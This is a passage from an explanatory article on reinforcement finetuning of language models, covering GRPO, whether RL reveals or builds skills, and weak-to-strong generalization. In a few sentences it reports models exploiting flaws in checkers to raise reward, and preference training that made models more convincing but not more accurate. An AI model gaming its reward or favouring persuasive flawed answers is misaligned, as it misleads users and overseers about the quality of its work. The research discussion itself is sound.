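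*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution chooses only among tokens that had some probability to begin with. This excludes no tokens in an ordinary language model, because every token starts with a probability above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. Even if the sampling program discards a token as too unlikely, later updates can raise its probability enough for the program to keep it.

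Developers can also repeat the procedure, replacing the reference model $\pi_0$ with the newly trained model at the start of each round, as in the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. In the ideal case with $\beta = 0.2$, each round multiplies the odds by 148 again. An answer that began at one in a million would reach 0.015% after one round, about 2% after two and about 77% after three. The penalty then limits how far the model can move in each round, but not its total distance from the pretrained model. The exploration limit still applies and is most severe in the first round, when a group of 16 samples has one chance in 62,500 of containing the answer.

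### Learning from problems the model can solve

The formula treats the probability of each complete answer to each prompt as if training could adjust it separately. But a network uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers. An update that makes the model more likely to check a sum in one answer will usually make checking more likely in other answers too, including answers to problems the model has never solved.

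Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use simple arithmetic to explain why improving single steps can matter so much. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training on single steps raises each to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$. The share of 16-sample groups with a usable signal then rises from about 4% to about 95%, even though the model was never rewarded for solving the whole problem. They tested this by training models only on single operations in made-up algebraic systems, then giving them chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates for the steps. They also warn that training for the highest average reward can sacrifice some skills to improve others.

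Adding easier problems also worked for the route-finding model. When Prakash and Buvanesh filled half the training set with maps that had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the ten-by-ten maps too, with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the smaller maps solved about 65% of the larger ones.

The easier problems had to require the same habits as the hard ones, though. Adding maps with two branches taught the model to try two branches and then answer, which didn't help on maps with ten. Maps with very short branches could be solved by looking up a connection in the list, so the model didn't learn to go back from a dead end. Including problems of every available difficulty worked, so developers don't have to guess which difficulty will help. The experiment used one artificial task and one small model, and the method still required problems that the model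 could sometimes solve.

Experiments are needed to determine how far a finetuning update generalizes. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to simplify logic circuits within a length limit that forced it to take shortcuts. On new circuits with new variable names, the model always applied the shortcuts it had needed in training. It also applied a closely related shortcut, which training had never required, to seven of the nine circuits where it would work. But it never used a differently structured shortcut in 11 opportunities.

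### Reward, imitation and training on successes

*DeepSeekMath* compares training methods by where the text comes from and how much weight each answer has in the update. For each method, the update is the weight times the gradient of the log probability of the text.

| Method | Who wrote the answers | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | People or another model | 1 | 1, if the examples include it |
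| Training on the model's own successes | The model | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO with one of four correct | The model | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Imitation has no exploration problem because someone else supplies the answer, so it is the obvious remedy when a model never succeeds. But it trains the model to reproduce the whole text, including the author's habits, and penalizes any departure from it, even an improvement.

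Training on the model's own successes removes the human author and keeps only answers that passed the check. It still copies each of those answers in full. Suppose two answers in a group of four are correct. A useless step appears in one of the correct answers and in both wrong ones. Training on successes makes the step more likely, since half of the accepted answers contain it. GRPO does the opposite. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that its pressure on any such feature has the same sign as

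$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where $n$ is the number of correct answers, $k^+$ the number of correct answers with the feature, and $k^-$ the number of wrong answers with it. Here that is $1/2 - 2/2 = -1/2$, so the step becomes less likely.

The two methods differ in degree. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, training on fresh successes moves the model in the same direction as training by reward. The methods diverge when groups are small and the program repeats the process many times. In a symbol-rewriting game where every step could be checked, the model trained on successes improved faster at first, but then levelled off and kept making many invalid rewrites. GRPO suppressed most of them. GRPO also did better in *DeepSeekMath*, but there it used graded scores from a trained reward model while the other method used a simple test for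 correctness, so GRPO's negative weights may not explain the whole advantage.

### Using knowledge in ways no author would

The reader in 2020 asked how a model could become more intelligent than people if it had only their writing to learn from. Part of the answer is that a model finetuned by reinforcement also learns from rewards.

On a mathematics forum, a wrong proof is more likely than a right one to be corrected in the next post, so a network can lower its loss by learning to tell them apart. But a confused beginner's proof is likely to continue with another mistake, so the network may be able to recognise a wrong proof and still write one.

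Training the model to imitate good mathematicians would only change whose proofs it learns to write, whereas a reward for valid proofs doesn't depend on whether anyone would have written them. The model could try six approaches, find that five fail, and finish the sixth. A textbook wouldn't print the failed attempts, but the whole output would still earn the full reward. If the starting model writes a valid proof 10% of the time, a perfect imitator of the same distribution stays at 10%, while the penalised ideal with $\beta = 0.2$ reaches 94%. Korbak and colleagues draw the same contrast more generally, between a generative model, which is supposed to capture a range of samples, and a policy, which is supposed to choose the best action.

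The update could also bring hidden knowledge into use. In some samples, the model's internal recognition of an error will happen to affect what it writes next, perhaps by making it redo the step. Those samples should succeed more often, so they will tend to have positive advantages, and training will strengthen the link between recognizing the error and responding to it. This is a plausible mechanism for what the 2020 respondent suggested, but the equations don't show that a particular network changes in this way.

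GRPO strengthens any behavior that raises the score, whether or not it draws on knowledge. This includes tricks that exploit a flaw in the checker, and Mroueh cites earlier work in which models used such tricks even with automatic checks when the penalty was weak. The proof example also assumes a reliable judge of proofs. The section on abilities that people cannot judge discusses where one might come from.

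The scores bring in new information as well. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit on average, and only about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time. But reinforcement runs score many answers. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers to each, so a single pass would produce over 9 million scores. A few bits can be enough to draw out a skill that a model already has, so the scores from a run of this size could also teach it new ones.

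## Whether reinforcement finetuning reveals skills or builds them

Mathematically, reinforcement finetuning can both bring out a skill the model rarely shows and teach it a new one. Since early 2025, researchers have been trying to find out which it does in practice, mostly with small open models and competition mathematics.

### Base models with more attempts

Yang Yue and colleagues set off much of the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with their reinforced versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reinforced models did better with one attempt per problem, but when given hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement mostly helped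 models find solutions the base model could already reach, and that it put some others out of reach. Finetuning on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, let models solve problems they had missed before.

A newer model shows the same pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The table gives the share of problems each model solved at least once.

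| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Reinforced model | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

The two curves can meet even if reinforcement has taught the model a good deal. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected pass@k over $N$ problems is

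$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-(1-p_i)^k\big)$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and that after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Its score with one attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to about 61%. Wang and colleagues, who trained models on single operations in made-up algebraic systems, explain the results of Yue and colleagues by saying that training makes models solve some problems almost every time and others less often than before.

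When k is large, a model is also more likely to get an AIME problem right by a lucky guess, which favours the model with more varied answers. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model gave 9.4 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the reinforced model.

Base models also don't always catch up. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with ordinary reinforcement learning as a baseline for their own method. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by half a point on average, but individual results varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH-500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 23.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2024.

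### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and, separately, with rewards for matching a wrong answer. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and wrong-answer rewards raised it by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers.

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, and in the simplest form of the update the model would learn nothing from it, because the increases and decreases in each token's probability would cancel on average. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to GRPO's clipping. If clipping limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% of its starting value, a token that starts at 85% can never reach the limit, because that would take it past 100%, while a token that starts at 2% reaches it at 2.4%. Clipping still limits how far both can fall, so over many random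 updates the tokens that were already likely tend to gain probability.

Whether reinforcement finetuning helps depends on what the model was already likely to do. Qwen2.5-Math wrote its solutions as code about 65% of the time, without running the code, and was more accurate when it did so. After training, even with spurious rewards, it wrote code more than 90% of the time. Llama and OLMo models had no habit that was both common and useful, and the same rewards often did not improve their accuracy.

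Memorisation may explain part of the difference. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

Most of this model's gain on this test must have come from something the network already had, because nothing else supplied any mathematics. But this conclusion doesn't carry over to other models, and the experiments on fresh problems suggest that correct rewards have an effect that random rewards can't produce.

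### Answers the grader could not read

Some gains from reinforcement finetuning are improvements in how a model presents its answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a small finetuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through 600 steps of GRPO. To see what changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from every stage of the finetuning, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

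Only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

The researchers also graded each answer twice. Strict grading required the right number inside the tags that training had rewarded, and lenient grading accepted the right number anywhere. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the improvement in this short run came from putting answers inside the tags. Adding the strengthened features directly to the original model's activations, with no reinforcement finetuning, brought its strict accuracy to 19.2%. When the researchers trained for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model did eventually get better at solving the problems.

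In another test, they found 29 school arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement finetuning and right afterwards. The wrong answers came from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. When the researchers sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

This result is less striking than it sounds, because the original model solved these problems in 23.5% of single samples. It provides little evidence about problems far beyond the model's reach. Du and colleagues found that putting worked examples in a base model's prompt nearly closed the gap with the reinforced model on GSM8K, but not on the harder MATH-500 problems. The examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8% on GSM8K, where the reinforced model scored 76.0%, and from 36.0% to 45.2% on MATH-500, where the reinforced model scored 61.4%.

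They also found a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these from the reinforced model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Yet forcing them to be active in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement. The formatting habit was easier to induce from outside than the improvement in arithmetic, perhaps because the reinforced model keeps the arithmetic features active throughout a long answer, while in the base model they fade.

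### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues asked how much a base model would have to copy from its reinforced version to match that version's scores. They had the base and reinforced versions of Qwen3-4B write each answer jointly. At every step, a program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If they matched, it sampled the token from the base model. If they differed, it wrote the reinforced model's choice, and the base model had to continue from there.

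The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. The table shows how the joint answers and several weaker forms of help did on the 120 AIME problems.

| How the answer was written | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| The same, taking the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, taking the reinforced model's token at disagreements | 18.4% |
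| Reinforced model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 8.4 of the 9.3 points that reinforcement added, or 90.5% (uncertainty range 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, borrowing recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

Every joint answer began with "Alright", the reinforced model's usual opening. Forcing that one word on the base model recovered 35% of the gain, which fits the earlier experiments with opening words. The reinforced model's later choices added more than the opening did. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places recovered little of the remaining gain, so it mattered that the choices came from the reinforced model.

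Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct joint answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16. Three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were words that open an answer or signal a pause for checking, such as "Wait". When the program forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where the reinforced model tended to, accuracy fell to 4.5%, because a fixed rule interrupts reasoning that was going well, while the reinforced model pauses when there is something to check.

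The 96% figure may not mean that the base model already had nearly all the skill it needed, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. A novice chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 may play far better than before, but that doesn't mean the novice had the grandmaster's skill all along. Most moves in a game are easy, and so are most tokens in a proof. If skill in mathematics consists largely of making the right choice at the few points where a wrong one is fatal, the skill could lie in the other 4% of tokens.

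The amount of information involved supports the same conclusion. The joint answers averaged 6,217 tokens, and specifying which 4% of those positions to change could take up to about 1,500 bits per answer, not counting what to write there, compared with about 4 bits for choosing an opening word. The true figure for the positions is lower, because the base model's own uncertainty partly predicts where the disagreements fall, but it is still enough for a substantial hint on every problem. The hints came from a network that had processed the whole solution so far.

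The same experiments count against the simplest version of the view that reinforcement reveals existing skills, which is that it only makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely. Power sampling does this without training, by sampling whole answers in proportion to a power of the base model's probability for them. With the fourth power, it raised the base model's MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling left more of them unfinished, so a longer limit might have improved its scores somewhat.

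With 256 attempts per problem, the joint answers solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the reinforced model. The joint answers' lead over the base model was nearly as large but less certain. So at least some of the reinforced model's choices are useful on problems that it doesn't solve by itself in 256 attempts. The reinforced model may do poorly with many attempts partly because its answers have become less varied, and Yue and colleagues' comparison can't separate that from a lack of skill.

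### Longer training, composition and harder problems

Some researchers have reported models that learned to solve problems the starting model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that most reinforcement runs had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically replaced the reference model so that the penalty for drifting from it would not hold training back. The trained model nearly always solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. When the models were allowed many attempts per problem, the improvement was greatest where the starting model had been weakest, and there was little or none on mathematics that it already did well.

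The model in this result had already trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't with a base model. Because the logic puzzles have unusual answer formats, the gain could also be the kind that Du and colleagues found, where a model learns mainly how to present what it can already work out.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to avoid such doubts in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each one does. Then they trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another, with no definitions in the prompt. The model learned to do this and could then handle longer chains than any it had trained on. Reinforcement learning on single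 functions didn't have this effect, and neither did finetuning on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different kind of puzzle, provided the model already knew that puzzle's basic moves.

Cai and colleagues tried to overcome the exploration limit directly. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those that a model never or almost never solved. They then finetuned the model on solutions to just 20 of these problems, written by a stronger model, and ran ordinary GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 on the AIME and MATH-500 tests rose by 9.8 points. The five starting models had failed 538 problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

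Another model wrote some of the solutions, so this isn't evidence about reinforcement alone, although 60 solutions is few. The low starting scores are a bigger worry. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt here, but DeepSeek reported 86% for it. The test conditions must have hidden most of what that model could do, probably by cutting its long answers short. The counts for another model don't match its published scores either. Those scores imply about 53 unsolved problems at the start, not the 86 reported. Some of the 226 may be problems a model could already solve but didn't finish in time.

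### A model with fully known training data

These disputes persist partly because nobody knows everything that was in the pretraining text. If a Qwen model uses a clever trick after reinforcement finetuning, the trick may have come from a web page. Abdulsalam and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training a small transformer from scratch on text they generated themselves.

The pretraining text came from a made-up grammar with 20 symbols. Each symbol has one to three longer strings it can expand into, and no two symbols share a string. For example, if $b$ expands to $dff$, then any $dff$ can contract back to $b$. The text was long chains of single expansions and contractions, chosen at random with no goal.

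After pretraining, the model had to contract a long string to a given symbol, writing out each step, within a limit of 256 tokens. At the first of five difficulty levels, the shortest solution by single contractions just fit within the limit. Each further level needed one more step, so a model that made only single contractions would exceed the limit at every level but the first. The reward depended on the final symbol and on whether each step began with the string that the previous one had produced, but not on whether the steps followed the grammar, so a model could earn it by inventing false rules.

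The researchers gave the pretrained model up to 1,024 attempts at each of 80 new problems, 16 per level.

| Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.3% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |

After GRPO on the first three levels, the model solved problems at all five levels within 16 attempts. Because the grammar is known, the researchers could check every step the model wrote. At first the model mostly got better at single contractions. From about the 5,000th training step it increasingly used shortcuts, and by about the 12,500th these outnumbered single contractions. One kind of shortcut collapses two successive contractions into one. If $ae$ contracts to $c$, and $bc$ to $a$, the model could go straight from $bae$ to $a$. Another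 kind carries out two unrelated contractions at once. Both kinds follow from the grammar, but neither appears as a step in the pretraining text. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model wrote were ones it had used at earlier stages.

GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples, so the first shortcuts must have been slips that happened to be valid. The pretrained model could therefore occasionally produce pieces of a solution, but it practically never produced a complete solution to a hard problem. It made 32,768 attempts on levels 4 and 5 without a success, which puts its average success rate there below about one in 11,000.

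The zeros depend on the 256-token limit, however. A level 4 problem needs only three more steps than will fit, and with more room the pretrained model might have solved some by working through every step. Reinforcement gave it a shorter method for a familiar kind of problem. The method is still new, because the model had to learn to do in one step what its training text always did in two.

Pretraining determined whether models reliably found shortcuts. The experiments varied how often one contraction followed another in the pretraining text. Models that had seen long runs of contractions found shortcuts early, while models that had rarely seen them never reliably did. In a control, the text had as many contractions overall but they were more scattered, and the model did not develop shortcuts to the same degree. This suggests that the model needed to see sustained reduction, not just isolated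 examples of the rules.

The researchers then tested whether any of this applies to a real language model, Qwen3-4B, using the logic circuits described earlier. They replaced the names of the logical operations with arbitrary tokens and used supervised finetuning to teach the model to remove one part of a circuit at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the length limit but hardly any longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty with 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut.

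This repeat is less conclusive than the original. Its baseline is the model after supervised finetuning, which had just taught it to work one step at a time and may have suppressed shortcuts that Qwen3-4B already knew. Simplifications such as "something or false equals something" appear in logic textbooks. The new names were meant to prevent the model from using such knowledge, but may not have done so.

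Checking the steps was informative in the grammar because the answer is the last step, but in ordinary language the answer may have little to do with the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks and measured how much its answers changed when they cut its reasoning short. In 19 of the tasks, the answers came to depend less on the reasoning. Where they depended on it little and the reasoning was also unclear to another model, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. A new style of reasoning after reinforcement finetuning is therefore weak evidence of a new skill unless the answers are shown to depend on that reasoning.

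### Selecting and improving strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what a model knew before reinforcement finetuning by teaching it themselves. Their problems use arithmetic with only 11 numbers, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and each problem gives the numbers new names. In half of the problems, the model applies a series of operations to a known number, and in the other half, it sees the operations and the result and has to find the starting number.

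Working forward through the operations suits the first kind of problem, and undoing them from the end suits the second. The researchers finetuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions with 2 to 5 operations that always went forward, always went backward, or used either direction at random. They then applied GRPO, using either problems of the same length or longer ones, and tested the models on problems with 6 to 9 operations.

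| Solutions shown before reinforcement | Before reinforcement | After, on 2–5 operations | After, on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods had largely learned which one suited which problem after about 40 training steps. It then grew more accurate at carrying them out. The other two models never discovered the method they had not seen. The forward-only model found the unknown starting number 10.7% of the time before reinforcement and 11.0% after it, while a random guess among 11 numbers would be right 9.1% of the time. Nearly all its successes on these problems must have been lucky guesses, and rewarding them did not teach it the missing method.

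A model could still improve a great deal at a method it already knew. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suit working backward. Training on harder problems produced this improvement, but training on problems of the length it had already seen did not.

The researchers also tried problems made of several smaller ones, where the answer to each part feeds into the next. If the supervised examples included some two-part problems, reinforcement extended the skill to problems with three, four and five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement did not help, even though the model could do each part separately.

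Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions by reinforcement. The exploration limit may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement on problems that combine two functions, which a model that knows both will sometimes get right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more parts, where a model that had never chained two may have succeeded too rarely to learn anything. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would also fit the route-finding model, which could not begin to learn until its training included easier maps.

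Whether such learning reveals skills or builds them depends partly on what counts as a new skill. Wang and colleagues looked at problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. After reinforcement on single operations alone, the model could reliably solve 22.6% of these problems, with an average success rate of about 60%. They consider this a new capability because, in their view, a model that fails under exhaustive sampling doesn't have the skill.

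But 128 attempts can miss a solution that a model is able to produce. In the earlier example of five steps, each right 30% of the time, a model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. The same problem could therefore count as beyond the model in one study and within its reach in another. In these experiments, finetuning made the model more reliable at single steps it could already do, and it also led the model to produce whole solutions that it effectively never produced before.

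The argument about latent ability depends more on which parts of a skill must exist before reinforcement, and the controlled experiments agree fairly well on these. Reinforcement improved steps the model could already do sometimes, selected among methods it had seen, and combined steps once the model had some success at combining them. It did not produce methods the model had shown no sign of. The shortcuts in the grammar come closest to an exception, but they were compressed versions of steps the model already knew.

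### Solutions to open mathematical problems

Nearly all of these experiments test models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on problems that people can already solve. The experiments can't show where a superhuman skill would come from, because none of the models had one. Math problems that no person has solved are a more direct test.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems when he died in 1996. Frontier AI systems have now solved some of them, but many are still open. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, announced a benchmark connected with these problems in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

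An open problem isn't always hard, since it may have had little attention or already have a solution that was overlooked. In October 2025, OpenAI staff credited GPT-5 with solving several Erdős problems, but the model had found existing papers that solved them. Finding those papers was useful and took wide knowledge, but the skill in the proofs belonged to the people who wrote them. When a system produces a proof that is new and correct, it does something people had not done, so at least in that instance the whole system has gone beyond the text it learned from.

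However, the system includes much more than a pretrained network, and AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, shows how much the other parts can contribute. It used Gemini models to propose changes to computer programs, tested each program with a reliable automatic check, and kept the best ones for further changes. After a long search, it found, among other results, a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. The Gemini models needed no further training for the task, but they had already been finetuned, so the result doesn't show what a base model could have done in their place.

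To divide the credit between pretraining and reinforcement, it would help to know how well the base model does on the same problems with many attempts, and how much training went into each stage. Developers of frontier systems rarely publish either. DeepSeek has been the most open. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement directly to a base model, with no supervised finetuning in between, and the model's score on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem rose from about 16% to over 70%. Reinforcement and the other finetuning for R1 and R1-Zero took about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million or so used to train the underlying model.

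Reinforcement's small share of compute is weak evidence that it reveals skills rather than builds them, because compute is a poor measure of what a stage of training teaches. A student may spend fifteen years at school and one on a thesis, and the thesis may still contain the only new idea. The proportion has also changed. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said its reinforcement ran at the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek also acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero did not start from ordinary human text alone.

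Pretraining clearly deserves some credit for frontier mathematics, because a network with random parameters would never earn its first reward. Pretraining, or something that does the same job, has to supply the language, definitions, standard techniques and enough competence for some attempts to succeed. The grammar experiment suggests it also has to supply them in a form that later training can build on.

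No public evidence shows that the base model already had the part of the skill that exceeds human ability. Suppose that a new proof depends on 200 difficult choices, and that reinforcement raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 99%. The trained model will complete the proof about 13% of the time, and the base model about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. No feasible amount of sampling from the base model would have revealed the proof, even though every part of it was in a sense latent, because the model made each choice correctly half the time. The rewards had to supply whatever distinguishes a right choice from a wrong one at each step.

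The real numbers could be quite different, because a proof usually has many possible routes, which would help the base model, and the choices aren't independent. A developer could find out more by running a base model on a newly solved problem with a proof checker and a large compute budget. If it succeeded, the ability was already there in a fairly strong sense. Failure would be harder to interpret, and the developer would need something like the bit counts used for finetuning to tell how much reinforcement had needed to teach the model.

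## Drawing out abilities that people cannot judge

Reinforcement finetuning can make a model better than the people who wrote its training text only if the reward is higher for a better answer than for a good human one. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. For a proof in ordinary prose, or for medical advice, developers usually rely on people's judgement, so the quality of human labels again limits the model, this time during finetuning.

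### Rewards from human preferences

In finetuning by human preference, the network that learns to predict people's judgements is called a *reward model*. It usually learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, and the difference between its scores for two answers gives the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a share $q$ of judges prefer A, the ideal difference in scores is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. In the formula for the ideal finetuned model with drift penalty $\beta$, this multiplies the odds of A against B by

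$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model sometimes writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem and equally often writes one with a subtle gap. If judges can't tell them apart, $q$ is 0.5 and the odds stay the same, so training doesn't draw out the ability to write the correct proof. If the flawed proof reads more smoothly and 70% of judges prefer it, then with $\beta = 0.2$ training multiplies its odds by $(0.7/0.3)^5 \approx 69$. The finetuned model would then write the correct proof only about 1.4% of the times it writes either one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

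This ceiling is still higher than the one for imitation. Developers can raise it further by having other models criticise an answer or break it into parts that people can judge, but the reward still depends on what people can recognise with that help.

Verifiable rewards avoid the problem, but *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) points out that they are unavailable for most tasks. Recorded outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or which of two research ideas worked better, cover some of the rest. But many questions have no recorded answer, such as whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model are safe to run.

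### Strong models with weak teachers

A reward model is a finetuned network and may not copy its judges exactly. An image classifier that fits human labels imperfectly can end up more accurate than the labels by luck, and a pretrained language model might do so more reliably if it already understands the subject well. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this idea, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. No superhuman model was available, so they used small models to stand in for people and large models for a superhuman one.

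They finetuned a small pretrained model on true labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then finetuned a much larger base model on those labels. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of the large model on the true labels, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

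$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The models had to answer 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, give the best move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred.

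| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
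| Human preferences between answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, which added about 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but they recovered the least performance on the preference task, which developers use to build reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

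### Why a student can beat its teacher

With unlimited labels and a perfect fit, the student would reproduce the teacher exactly, and the PGR would be zero. A student can do better because it has limited training and starts with knowledge of its own. Suppose a small teacher model correctly classifies 80% of film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A large pretrained student already distinguishes praise from complaint, which is enough to match 80% of the teacher's labels. To match the rest, it would have to learn which reviews the teacher mislabels, and that takes many more examples.

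Burns and colleagues found some direct support for the idea that finetuning on flawed labels can draw out latent abilities. A linear probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on a base model's activations, while finetuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. When they first finetuned the model on labels from a weaker teacher model and then trained the probe on true labels, the probe reached 78%. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them.

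The students still copied some of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 points, but finding the peak requires the true labels.

The remedy that worked best on the language questions adds a second target to the loss:

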